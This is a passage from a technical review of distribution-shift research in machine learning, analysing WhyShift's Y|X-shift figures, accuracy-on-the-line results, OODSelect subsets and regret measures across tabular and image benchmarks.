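There is also some evidence that the size of the Y|X part predicts which remedy will help. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, rewrote census records as text, used a language model to turn the text into numerical features and trained a small neural network on them. They then continued the training on 32 labelled records from the target state. On the insurance task, this improved performance by an average of 1.2 points over 2,550 pairs of states, but by 5.4 points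 over the 500 pairs with the largest Y|X part. Liu and colleagues would predict this, although there is also more room for improvement where performance has dropped more. A stricter test would compare these pairs with pairs where X-shifts caused equally large drops.

### How often Y|X-shifts cause the drop

The best-known finding from WhyShift is that Y|X-shifts predominate, but the 2023 paper gives inconsistent figures for it. In the introduction, Liu and colleagues write that 169 pairs lost more than 8 points of accuracy and that 80% of these drops were mainly due to Y|X-shifts. Namkoong repeated the 80% figure in his talk. Later in the paper, they put the proportion at 87.2% for the same 169 pairs and add that the Y|X part exceeded 60% of the drop in 70.2% of pairs.

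The 169 pairs cannot all have had such large drops. They are all the natural pairs in the settings that the paper examines in detail: 50 each for income, address and insurance, 13 for accidents, 3 for taxis and 3 for later years. In one of them, New York from 2010 to 2017, accuracy fell by only 6.4 points. According to the paper's list of all settings, at most 105 of the 169 pairs lost more than 5 points.

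An appendix has a more plausible account, in which Liu and colleagues start from the 169 pairs, keep those with drops above 8 points and calculate the percentages from what is left. No whole number of pairs out of 169 comes to 87.2%, but 41 out of 47 does, and 33 out of 47 is 70.2%. (Twice these numbers, out of 94, would fit equally well.)

The 80% may come from a different count. For each of the 22 settings, the paper lists how many pairs lost more than 5 points and how many of these drops were mainly of one type. Across the settings, Y|X-shifts account for 280 of 350 pairs, or exactly 80%. But one row must be wrong, because it counts 31 accident pairs with California as the source when there are only 13 targets. The documentation for the benchmark's software, *WhyShift* (Tsinghua University and Columbia University), has the same error.

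The next table leaves out that row and the two synthetic settings.

| Task and type of domain | Input columns | Pairs | Pairs that lost more than 5 points | Of these, mainly Y given X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income, states | 9 | 200 | 69 | 67 (97%) |
| Same address, states | 21 | 200 | 99 | 84 (85%) |
| Public insurance, states | 18 | 200 | 115 | 104 (90%) |
| Taxi ride, cities | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 (80%) |
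| Accident delay, states | 47 | 39 | 25 | 12 (48%) |
| Public insurance, years | 18 | 6 | 4 | 0 (0%) |
| Total | | 651 | 317 | 271 (85%) |

The main finding still holds after these corrections. When a model in this collection loses much accuracy in a new place, the cause is usually a Y|X-shift. However, accuracy fell by more than 5 points in fewer than half of the pairs. For the Californian income classifier, it fell that much in only 14 of 50 places.

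The result also varies between tasks. X-shifts dominate three of the four accident settings in Liu and colleagues' list, although they write that among natural shifts, X-shifts are prominent only over time. California is the source in one of those three settings, so the pair they examine in detail, California and Oregon, seems unusual for its setting.

### Objections to the finding

The sample is narrow, because 600 of the 664 natural pairs in the 22 settings compare the 50 US states and Puerto Rico in a single census survey. These pairs are not independent, since each source model is used for 50 of them and the same targets recur in every census setting. Zeng and colleagues examined 7,650 pairs, but these are all the possible pairings of the same 51 places on the same three tasks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark covers only economics and transport, and that medical data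 might show other kinds of shift. TableShift, by Gardner and colleagues, has 15 tasks from finance, education, healthcare and other fields, and would be a good place to repeat the count.

The 85% figure also depends on the choice of domains. Liu and colleagues left out demographic groups, which earlier tabular benchmarks had used, partly because Y|X-shifts between them seemed weak. A model trained on the largest group did almost as well on the smallest as a model trained for that group. Including such groups would probably have made Y|X-shifts less prominent. Leaving them out is reasonable for a benchmark meant to contain shifts that others lacked, but it limits what we can conclude from the 85% about tabular data in general.

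Another objection is that Y|X-shifts depend on which columns the data include, as the English proficiency example showed. The income task has only nine columns, although the underlying survey covers much more, so part of the 97% in the table may be due to the small number of columns. The accident data have 47 columns and the lowest share of Y|X-shifts between places, which fits this explanation, but they differ from the census data in many other ways. Testing the explanation would require running DISDE on the same pairs of states while gradually adding columns from the survey.

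Whatever its origin, the shift is real for a developer who has only those nine columns. The objection applies to claims about tabular data in general, and it supports Liu and colleagues' advice to look for missing variables.

A developer who knows that a loss comes from a Y|X-shift may also not know how to reduce it. In the lending example, 10 of the 20 points come from a Y|X-shift, yet most customers of every type still repay in the new city. Predicting repayment for everyone is still the most accurate rule, so retraining on target data would recover nothing. To improve accuracy, the lender would need another variable, such as the applicant's income. If more than half of the new customers had defaulted, retraining would have helped. A developer therefore needs both DISDE, which measures how much loss a shift causes, and regret, which measures how much of the loss a better model could avoid.

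In other cases, adjusting for how often each outcome occurs may be enough. A strict label shift changes P(Y|X), as the influenza example showed, so DISDE attributes some of its effect to a Y|X-shift. High incomes are about a quarter as common in Puerto Rico as in California, so some of the 89% could come from label shift. Gardner and colleagues found that performance drops in TableShift were related to changes in outcome frequency. Cai and colleagues point out that running DISDE on Y instead of X measures how much of a drop comes from label shift.

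DISDE's result also depends on the model. Suppose the lender had used a worse model that predicted default for new customers. Since new customers default more often in the new city, this prediction would be right more often there. The drop would be 15 points instead of 20, and the Y|X-shift would account for only 2 of them instead of 10, even though the customers and their behaviour are the same. WhyShift's shares are for XGBoost, and another method could have different ones on the same data.

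Finally, Cai and colleagues state that DISDE is invalid without overlap between source and target. Where the overlap is small, the Y|X part describes only a small and perhaps unusual group. Half of the lender's new applicants are businesses, which lie outside S, and DISDE counts the 7 points for the step from S to Q as an X-shift. Businesses in the first city might have defaulted less often than those in the second, but no data exist to check this. More columns usually make it easier for a classifier to distinguish two places, which leaves less overlap. This could be another reason why X-shifts appear so often in the accident data.

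### Whether WILDS contains Y|X-shifts

Liu and colleagues list WILDS among the benchmarks that focus only on X-shifts. They base this on the argument that the pixels or words usually contain what determines the label, rather than on measurement. Zeng and colleagues argue similarly for vision.

This reasoning suits several of the ten datasets. A pathologist marking a tumour or a biologist naming the animal in a photo should apply the same standard whichever hospital or camera the image comes from. In five of the datasets, however, the label does not come from someone who inspected the input. It is the treatment the cells received (RxRx1), a laboratory test result (OGB-MolPCBA), the wealth households reported in a survey (PovertyMap), the rating a reviewer chose (Amazon) or the next token a programmer wrote (Py150).

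For some of these datasets, P(Y|X) may still be stable. A molecule's structure largely determines how it behaves in a given test, so moving to new molecules is mainly an X-shift. The argument is much weaker for Amazon and PovertyMap.

The relation between a review's text and its rating can differ from reviewer to reviewer. If half of all reviewers would give four stars to a product they describe as "Works well, but delivery was slow" and half would give it three, a model that sees only the text has to predict the same rating for everyone. For any one reviewer, it will be consistently right or consistently wrong on that text.

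Whether this counts as a Y|X-shift depends on whether we compare whole datasets or individual reviewers. Individual habits average out over a large random mix of reviewers, so the training and test sets as a whole may have the same P(Y|X). But the official score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, who may well rate differently from most. No method of training on the text alone would fix this, because the model would need the reviewer's earlier ratings.

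In PovertyMap, the model predicts wealth from satellite images of countries that were not in the training data. Villages in two countries can look alike in these images while differences in prices, wages or money sent from abroad leave households in one country owning more. The images don't show these differences, so the country is a missing variable, much as location is when predicting the rent of a flat. There may also be an X-shift, since landscapes and building materials vary between countries.

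The published scores cannot show whether the images from the test countries were unfamiliar or their relation to wealth had changed. Training on data that included those countries improved the predictions, but such data would help in either case.

Cai and colleagues applied DISDE to one WILDS dataset, FMoW. They used the features that the network computes just before its final prediction, because raw images have too many dimensions for a simple comparison of densities. For a model trained with ordinary ERM, accuracy was 7.4 points lower on the later images. The change in Y given these features contributed −0.04 points, with a standard error of 0.4, and changes in the features explained the rest. Liu and colleagues' inference therefore appears to hold for ERM on this dataset.

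The result was very different for a model trained with DANN, which pushes the network toward features with the same distribution in source and target. Its drop was almost as large, at 7.0 points, but 5.3 of those points came from a change in the relation between features and labels. DANN had made the source and target features more alike, as intended, but images with similar features now had different labels more often in the target than in the source. Since the images and labels were the same for both models, a Y|X-shift in a network's features can arise from the training method, even if the relation between the images and their labels is stable.

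The FMoW analysis also concerns average accuracy, while accuracy falls most in the worst region. DISDE does not apply directly to worst-group scores, but an analyst could run it on the African images alone, comparing earlier with later years.

The same approach could resolve the question for the two doubtful datasets. For PovertyMap, it would mean choosing one training country and one test country, replacing the correlation with an average error, and checking that enough villages look similar in both countries. For Amazon, it would mean comparing one reviewer, or a group with similar habits, with all the others. Grouping would probably be necessary because most reviewers have written too few reviews for a reliable individual estimate.

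## Whether accuracy before a shift predicts accuracy after it

Researchers have tested thousands of models to see whether higher ID accuracy goes with higher OOD accuracy, and the answer depends heavily on which models and data they plot together. If the model with the highest ID accuracy nearly always had the highest OOD accuracy, a developer could choose a model using source data alone, and training methods that give up ID accuracy for robustness would make little sense. WILDS and WhyShift would still show how far accuracy falls, but they would rarely change anyone's choice of model.

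### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) named the pattern in *Accuracy on the Line*. For each pair of source and target distributions, they trained many models on the source, tested each on both and plotted one point per model. The models ranged from nearest neighbours and logistic regression to large image networks, and some were trained on only 1% of the training data. The experiments involved more than 3,000 models and 100,000 evaluations.

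They rescaled both axes with the probit function, Φ⁻¹, which converts an accuracy into a position on the normal curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. This stretches the scale near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. On these axes the models often lay close to a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that a straight line in ID accuracy explains.

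| Source | Target | Models | R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos in ten classes) | CIFAR-10.2, a new collection made in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet (photos in 1,000 classes) | ImageNet-V2, a new collection made in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, photos from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| FMoW | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
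| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

The lines ran below the diagonal, so models still lost accuracy on the target, but the loss was predictable. Training a model for longer, adding source data or changing its settings moved the model along the same line. On this view, a robustness method is useful only if it raises a model's target accuracy above what the line predicts.

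Miller and colleagues tested three of the ten WILDS datasets and got a different result on each. On FMoW, OOD performance closely followed a linear trend with ID performance, although the OOD score is accuracy in the worst region. On iWildCam, pretrained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch, which fit their own line only loosely. Camelyon17 showed no linear trend. Among models with about 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Much of this spread remained after averaging each model over ten training runs. Strong random alterations of the training images reduced the spread but did not remove it.

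Stain colour causes most of the drop in accuracy on Camelyon17, so a likely explanation is that these models rely on colour to different degrees. ID accuracy would not show this, because relying on colour does not lower accuracy at the training hospitals.

Miller and colleagues concluded that improving in-distribution accuracy reliably improves out-of-distribution accuracy on many shifts, but they left open whether this is the best way to raise out-of-distribution accuracy.

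### Why the models fall on a line

Miller and colleagues also offer a simple theory of the line. Let the outcome y be +1 or −1, and draw the inputs for each outcome from a normal distribution with mean yμ and standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ then has accuracy Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖). In the target, the mean becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length one, and the standard deviation becomes γσ. Substituting these values gives

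Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/γσ) · (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

The last factor is the cosine of the angle between the classifier's weights and the direction of the shift. With many input dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction, so this term is close to zero. Every classifier then lies near a single line with slope α/γ. If the slope is 0.7, a model with 84% ID accuracy has about 76% OOD accuracy, and one with 98% has about 92%.

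The theory does not require an X-shift. The change from μ to αμ + βΔ alters P(Y|X), because the component of the input along Δ now helps predict the outcome, which it did not do in the source. The best classifier for the target therefore differs from the best one for the source. Accuracies before and after the shift still fall on a line because no source-trained model gives more weight to Δ than any other.

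The linear relation between ID and OOD accuracy breaks down when the shift is related to what the models learned. Miller and colleagues note that the relation can be highly non-linear if an adversary who knows the models chooses Δ. A shortcut whose correlation with the label reverses in the target would have a similar effect, since Δ would then point against a feature that some models use more than others.

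The theory also assumes that the shift preserves the pattern of correlations among the inputs, apart from its scale. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding two kinds of noise to CIFAR-10 photos. Noise that was independent across pixels gave an R² of 0.44, while noise with the same correlations as the photos gave 0.93.

### Two tabular benchmarks, two answers

TableShift and WhyShift appeared in the same year and seem to contradict each other on whether the line holds for tabular data.

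Gardner and colleagues built TableShift from 15 public datasets with real data, at least 1,000 observations and a yes-or-no outcome. Each had to show a statistically significant drop in accuracy after the shift for well-tuned ordinary models. The tasks include predicting whether a pupil at a new school answers the next question correctly, whether a borrower repays a home loan, and whether a hospital patient will develop sepsis within six hours. The best ordinary model's drop ranges from 1.25 points when predicting income in a new region to 34.5 points when predicting pupils' answers at a new school.

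Gardner and colleagues compared 19 types of model, from tree ensembles to distributionally robust optimization and invariance methods. For each task, they tried 100 settings per type and kept the one with the best accuracy on held-out source data. Across all tasks and types, in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy had a correlation of 0.81, so ID accuracy alone explains about 66% of the variance in OOD accuracy. ID accuracy and the change in outcome frequency between source and target together explained 99%. The four tasks with the largest changes in outcome frequency also had the four largest drops in accuracy.

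Liu and colleagues plotted each of WhyShift's seven selected settings separately, with one point for every configuration of their 22 methods. The next table lists the R² for each setting beside the part of the drop that DISDE attributes to a Y|X-shift. The figures in points are the total drop multiplied by the share attributed to that shift.

| Setting | Share of drop from Y given X | The same in points | R² |
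| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income, younger to older Californians (synthetic) | 0% | 0.0 | 0.84 |
| Public insurance, New York 2010 to 2017 | 13% | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Taxi ride, New York City to Bogotá | 100% | 16.1 | 0.51 |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 62% | 10.2 | 0.38 |
| Same address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 82% | 6.8 | 0.37 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 89% | 9.2 | 0.19 |
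| Accident delay, California to Oregon | 60% | 13.0 | 0.04 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on the line fails under Y|X-shifts. The two settings where X-shifts dominate do have the highest R² values, but among the other five, R² if anything rises with the Y|X share. The taxi setting has the largest Y|X part by either measure and the best fit of the five, while the accident setting has the smallest share and almost no fit. The top two settings also differ from the rest in that each compares people within one state, and one of them is synthetic. Seven settings are too few to tell whether the type of shift or these other differences explain the better fit.

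The Gaussian theory suggests that the size of the Y|X part might be a poor guide because the link between accuracy before and after the shift depends on whether the models differ in how much they rely on whatever changed. High incomes are much rarer in Puerto Rico than in California, so a model that predicts low incomes more readily loses accuracy in California and may gain it in Puerto Rico. Some of the 22 methods rebalance the training data, which changes how readily a model predicts each outcome, so these methods may account for part of the scatter.

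The benchmarks seem to contradict each other mostly because the teams grouped their results differently when plotting them. Gardner and colleagues pooled their tasks, and some tasks are easier than others both before and after a shift. That difference alone can make accuracy before a shift correlate with accuracy after it.

| | ID accuracy of three models | OOD accuracy of the same models |
| --- | --- | --- |
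| Hard task | 70%, 71%, 72% | 66%, 65%, 64% |
| Medium task | 80%, 81%, 82% | 76%, 75%, 74% |
| Easy task | 90%, 91%, 92% | 86%, 85%, 84% |

The correlation between accuracy before and after the shift is 0.98 across all nine points but −1 within every task. Choosing the model with the highest ID accuracy for a task would therefore always select the one with the lowest accuracy after the shift. Reddy and colleagues' simulation of Simpson's paradox had the same structure.

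The 99% figure has the same limitation. The change in outcome frequency is the same for every model trained on a task, so adding it to the regression can explain why accuracy falls further on one task than on another but not why one model beats another on the same task. A pooled correlation of 0.81 is compatible with a strong, weak or negative relation within each of TableShift's tasks. Subtracting each task's average from its ID and OOD accuracies before calculating the correlation would show which it is.

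R² also depends on how widely the models' ID accuracies are spread. Suppose OOD accuracy rises one point for each point of ID accuracy, plus random variation with a standard deviation of one point. R² is 0.99 if the models' ID accuracies are spread evenly over 30 points, but 0.25 if they are spread evenly over 2, although the underlying relation is the same. Miller and colleagues deliberately included very weak models, which widens the spread and raises R². A developer choosing among a few well-tuned candidates is closer to the 2-point case.

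The pooled correlation can still help an organisation identify which of its applications is likely to have the lowest accuracy after a shift. But someone choosing a model for Puerto Rico needs to know whether models with higher ID accuracy are also more accurate there, and WhyShift gives little reason to expect that they are.

### Shortcuts that still help in the target

In their 2025 paper on misspecified benchmarks, Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a benchmark with accuracy on the line cannot test whether a method avoids shortcuts, because its target data contain no shift that would make using a shortcut hurt a model's accuracy. Many researchers had instead taken accuracy on the line as a sign that spurious correlations rarely do harm in practice.

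The collapsed-lung case makes the argument concrete. Suppose half the X-rays in a dataset show a collapsed lung. A model can judge the lung itself, which gives the right answer for 80% of images at any hospital. It can also look for a chest tube, whose presence or absence matches the diagnosis in 90% of the source images. Now consider a range of models, each of which follows the tube on a share w of the images, chosen at random, and the lung on the rest. If the tube matches the diagnosis in q% of the target images, then

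ID accuracy = 80 + 10w

OOD accuracy = 80 + (q − 80)w

Both change in proportion to w, so the models always lie on a straight line with slope (q − 80)/10. The table shows four cases.

| Data | Tube matches diagnosis | Accuracy using the lung only | Half and half | Tube only | Slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source hospital | 90% | 80% | 85% | 90% | |
| Similar hospital | 85% | 80% | 82.5% | 85% | +0.5 |
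| Emergency department, before treatment | 50% | 80% | 65% | 50% | −3 |
| Correlation reversed | 10% | 80% | 45% | 10% | −7 |

The model that relies only on chest tubes classifies every emergency department patient as healthy, because none of them has a tube yet. It misses every collapsed lung, but its accuracy is still 50% because half the patients are healthy. At the similar hospital, the same model is the most accurate. A benchmark built from the original hospital and the similar one would therefore show "accuracy on the line", meaning that accuracy before the shift predicts accuracy after it, and would rank the model that uses the shortcut first.

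The slope turns negative when q falls below 80, where the tube becomes less reliable than the lung. Salaudeen and colleagues' general condition has the same form. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper from the group, states the condition as a non-causal correlation that reverses in the target or becomes sufficiently weak relative to the noise. It proves that benchmarks meeting this condition should not have a strong positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy.

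Simulations support this account. In *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a model could use an object's shape or its colour, and colour matched the label in 98% of training cases and 2% of test cases. Ordinary training reached nearly 99% accuracy before the shift and 14% after it, while a model restricted to shape stayed near 85% before and after. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025), a regression on all features predicted better than one on a causal feature alone when the features' relations to the outcome stayed the same, and worse when those of the non-causal features flipped.

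According to Stanford HAI, Salaudeen and colleagues examined popular image datasets from WILDS and from DomainBed, a suite whose image datasets vary in artistic style, photographic source or camera location, and judged many of them misspecified by this standard. They also found that spurious correlations were a concern in CivilComments, a dataset of comments. Colored MNIST meets the standard when the −90% domain is the target, because the colours there point to the wrong label.

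The judgement applies to a particular split, not to a whole dataset. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, adding a −80% domain to Colored MNIST brought worst-domain accuracy much closer to the median, because colour in the new domain correlated with the label in the same direction as in the −90% domain. The amount of training data also matters. In one Colored MNIST experiment in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), an ordinarily trained model was 13 points less accurate after the shift than a greyscale reference model when both had 500 training examples, but only 3 points less accurate when both had 2,000.

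The argument gives good reason to treat a line as evidence that a benchmark does not test for shortcuts, but the lack of a line is not evidence that it does. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that mislabelled data together with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative. Independent pixel noise weakened the line on CIFAR-10 without reversing any shortcut, and missing variables may have weakened it between California and Puerto Rico. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend selecting benchmarks that lack a line as a first step, but selecting on that basis alone would include some that test something other than shortcuts.

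A benchmark can still be useful when its results fall on a line. A developer whose next customer is a similar hospital that treats patients at the same stage should want the model that uses the tube. People who see the line as good news and people who see it as a flaw in the benchmark can accept the same plots. They disagree about how often deployment looks like the emergency department, and benchmark accuracy doesn't measure that.

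The line also depends on which models are compared. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked at a more varied set of models and found negative relations on several natural datasets. If every model in a plot uses the same shortcut to the same degree, the plot can't show whether a different kind of model would do better. Teney and colleagues point out that where the relation is negative, studies that select models by ID accuracy, as is common, will discard the best models before testing them on the target.

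### Searching for subsets where the relation reverses

If most patients in a target dataset have tubes, accuracy over the whole dataset can lie on the line even though the shortcut harms the patients without tubes. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by a different team with the same first author, introduces OODSelect, a method for finding such groups.

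They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset on the usual source data, varying the architecture, pretraining and settings. For each model they recorded its ID accuracy and which target examples it classified correctly. OODSelect then searches for the subset of target examples, of a chosen size S, on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with ID accuracy across models. There are too many subsets to try them all, so the method gives every example a weight between zero and one and adjusts the weights step by step to lower the correlation, with a penalty that keeps their sum near S.

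On Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photos whose target is a new camera location, in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy had a correlation of 0.89. OODSelect found about 1,000 photos, 16% of the target, on which the correlation was −0.77. These included infrared shots and photos of partly hidden animals. The photos it left out tended to resemble the training data, such as daylight shots of bobcats in the middle of the frame.

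The next table shows the largest subset for each dataset on which the correlation was −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Target | Examples in target | Largest subset | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays | A fifth collection of X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | Comments mentioning other identities | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17 | Fifth hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
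| VLCS | Photos from another collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17 | Fourth hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | New camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | Sketches instead of photos and paintings | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The most striking case is the chest X-rays, where the task is to tell images with any abnormal finding from those without. Across models, the correlation between accuracy before and after the shift was 0.86 on the full target and −0.60 on the selected 55,000 images.

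Anyone who searches through enough subsets will find some with a negative correlation. Even if every model made its mistakes at random, one could pick out the images that weak models happened to get right and strong models happened to get wrong. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues choose the subset with one group of models and calculate the correlation with another. The correlation stayed negative in the second group. It would have returned to its usual positive value if the subset reflected only the lucky guesses of the first group.

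Similar networks may share quirks, so the OODSelect paper repeated the test with each architecture family on only one side of the split. On chest X-rays, the paper's example, the effect became weaker but did not disappear. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation of the full target. On the images that most models misclassified, the correlation was near zero, so OODSelect does not simply pick hard images. Rank correlations, which outliers affect less, gave similar results, and subsets of different sizes overlapped more than expected by chance. The search found little on PACS, which also suggests that it does not succeed automatically.

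These controls deal well with chance, but the sizes in the table are easy to misread. Images that every model classifies correctly don't affect the correlation, so OODSelect can add them to a subset without changing the correlation's sign. An invented example has a target of 1,300 images and two models, A and B, where B has the higher ID accuracy.

| Images | Number | Correct for model A | Correct for model B |
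| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy for both | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Harder for B | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Harder for A | 300 | 150 | 270 |
| All | 1,300 | 1,110 (85%) | 1,210 (93%) |

In the first two rows together, which make up 77% of the target, A is right on 96% of images and B on 94%. So B, the more accurate model on the source data, is worse on this group as a whole. But only 100 images produce this result, the loss is 2 points, and B is still the better choice overall. The real subsets may be less padded with images that don't contribute to the loss. Checking this would require the number of images on which accuracy itself falls as ID accuracy rises, and the size of the fall in points.

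MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, a news article about the work, overstates the finding. It states that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. But the models were trained on four collections of X-rays, and the 75% figure is for a group of images that the researchers selected for its negative correlation.

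It is also uncertain whether shortcuts are the cause. Mislabelled images would produce a similar pattern, even in models that weren't used to select the images, because a better model's predictions differ from wrong labels more often. Salaudeen and colleagues see the near-zero correlation on the most misclassified images as evidence against this explanation, but those images probably include both label errors and cases that are hard for all models. Vision-language models that had no training on the source data provide further evidence against it. Their accuracy on the selected chest X-rays had a correlation of 0.94 with their accuracy on the source images. If wrong labels were the main cause, these models should have shown some sign of the reversal too. This evidence is weak, since models that fail even on easy images would show a positive correlation in any case.

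Where records exist, the subsets differ from the rest in recognisable ways. The category "Pleural Other", which covers less common conditions of the lining of the lungs, appeared in 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of the full target. The proportions by sex, race and the presence of medical devices also differed. For datasets without such records, the team asked AI models to describe the differences, but their descriptions were inconsistent. The lack of a consistent description limits the practical use of OODSelect because the controls hold out models but not images, so a hospital cannot yet tell whether a new patient belongs to the group for whom the better model does worse.

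The results are nonetheless hard to reconcile with the idea that a strong overall correlation rules out harm from shortcuts. Salaudeen and colleagues write cautiously in their conference abstract that the line "can be an artifact" of combining different kinds of examples, and their evidence supports that wording.

### Checking for a line without target labels

OODSelect and every plot in this debate require labelled target data, which developers often lack before deployment. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a test for the line that needs no target labels. The developer measures how often each pair of models gives the same answer, first on source data and then on target data. If these agreement rates lie on a straight line on probit axes, the models' accuracies should lie on a line with the same slope and intercept. The developer can then choose the model with the highest ID accuracy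 and estimate its accuracy on the target.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods of predicting OOD accuracy without target labels, including agreement, on 1,444 models and 29 datasets. Most of the methods did well on synthetic corruptions, which earlier studies had mainly used, but generally failed on natural shifts, which matter most here.

Shared shortcuts are a particular problem for the agreement test. If all the candidate models diagnose a collapsed lung by looking for a chest tube, they will agree as often in the emergency department as they did at the source hospital, and they will all miss the patients without one. A hundred labelled X-rays from the emergency department would usually be enough to tell a model that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 50% of the time.

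## Accuracy drop, worst-group accuracy and regret

A hundred labelled X-rays from an emergency department can show that a model is right only half the time there, but not whether another model would do better, which a developer needs to know before paying for retraining. The accuracy drop is the difference between a model's accuracy on the source and on the target, and worst-group accuracy is its accuracy on the group for which it does worst. Regret is how much worse the model does than the best model for the target.

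### Regret, relative regret and worst-case regret

Let L_Q(f) be the average loss of model f on target Q, and let F be a class of models, such as all logistic regressions on the same columns. Then

Regret_Q(f) = L_Q(f) − min over g in F of L_Q(g)

Relative regret_Q(f) = L_Q(f) / [min over g in F of L_Q(g)] − 1

Worst-case regret(f) = max over Q in U of Regret_Q(f)

U is a stated set of targets. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, L_Q(f) is the error rate. Regret is then the accuracy the developer would gain by switching to the best model in F.

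Suppose a model that predicts readmissions is right for 85% of patients at the hospital where it was trained. The table shows its results at three other hospitals.

| Hospital | Accuracy of the model | Drop (points) | Best possible accuracy | Regret (points) | Relative regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North | 75% | 10 | 75% | 0 | 0% |
| East | 75% | 10 | 83% | 8 | 47% |
| West | 85% | 0 | 93% | 8 | 114% |

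At North, accuracy drops 10 points but regret is zero, because its patients are harder to predict from these columns and a model trained on North's own records would do no better. The same drop at East is mostly avoidable. At West, accuracy hasn't fallen, so a benchmark that reports only drops would show no problem, even though a better model would avoid more than half of the errors.

Regret is the same at East and West, but relative regret is higher at West because West has fewer unavoidable errors. This makes relative regret useful for comparing easy tasks with hard ones, but it can also make a small gap look large. For example, if the error rate is 0.3% and the lowest possible is 0.1%, relative regret is 200%, even though the model makes only two extra mistakes per thousand predictions.

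### Relative regret in WhyShift

Liu and colleagues used relative regret to argue that familiar tabular benchmarks contain little change in P(Y|X). In each of five datasets, they trained XGBoost on the largest group by sex and race and tested it on the smallest. In Adult, a census dataset about income, they trained on white men and tested on non-white women. The other datasets were BRFSS (a health survey), COMPAS (records of criminal defendants) and the public insurance and income tasks from the American Community Survey. Relative regret was small in all five, and much larger in most of WhyShift's seven settings.

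The accuracies in the paper imply a lower bound on regret for the shift from California to Puerto Rico. All 22 methods had an error rate of at least 26% in Puerto Rico, compared with 11% for predicting a low income for everyone. Regret is therefore at least 15 points, or 136% in relative terms (0.26/0.11 − 1), although accuracy dropped by only 10.3 points. Incomes are easier to predict in Puerto Rico than in California, so the drop understates regret, as it did for the hospital called West.

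Liu and colleagues infer from the small regrets that P(Y|X) is largely the same across the five demographic splits. This is plausible, but small regret doesn't prove it. In the earlier lending example, default rates rose but the best rule stayed the same, so regret was zero. The smallest groups may also contain too few people to train a good reference model, which would make regret look lower than it is. Koh and colleagues point out that COMPAS has only a few thousand rows in total.

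The comparison also measures regret at only one target per setting, whereas worst-case regret is the maximum over a set of targets. A model with low regret at one target may have high regret at another. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) tested image classifiers on handwritten digits with ten increasing levels of noise. The models that did best under mild noise were often much worse than others under stronger noise. In one case, the best models at one noise level lost an average of more than 10% of their accuracy at a slightly higher level.

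Later work has computed worst-case regret in simulations, where researchers know the best model for every target. *Guided Uncertainty-Aware Robust Domain Transfer* (2026) proposes a regression method called GUARD and measures its largest regret, defined as the squared error in the estimated coefficients, over sets of possible future populations. The largest regret ranged from 0.009 down to 0.004 in one simulation and from 0.018 down to 0.010 in another, which searched a differently centred set of populations. A worst-case regret can therefore be interpreted only alongside the set of targets over which it was computed.

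WhyShift's data would allow a similar calculation on real shifts, because each census source has 50 labelled targets. This would require training a reference model in each of the 50 places and reporting the largest gap.

### How the type of shift limits regret

An X-shift leaves the best prediction for each input unchanged, so regret can approach zero across a whole set of targets if the inputs overlap, the model is flexible enough and there is enough data.

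An inflexible model can have regret even under a pure X-shift. Suppose a condition affects most people under 25 and most people over 70 but few in between, and the model can use only one age cut-off. The best such model flags everyone under 25 in a mostly young population and everyone over 70 in a mostly old one. Both populations have the same risk at each age, but the model that is best for one does badly in the other.

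Under a Y|X-shift, a model may have unavoidable regret even if it is perfectly flexible and has unlimited data. For example, suppose a region of inputs, such as college-educated managers, makes up a share m of each of two targets. In this region, the outcome is positive with probability p₁ < 1/2 in the first target and p₂ > 1/2 in the second. A model given only these inputs must assign the region the same label in both targets.

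If the model predicts a positive outcome, it is wrong on a share m(1 − p₁) of the first target. The best label there is negative, which is wrong on only mp₁, so the regret is m(1 − 2p₁).

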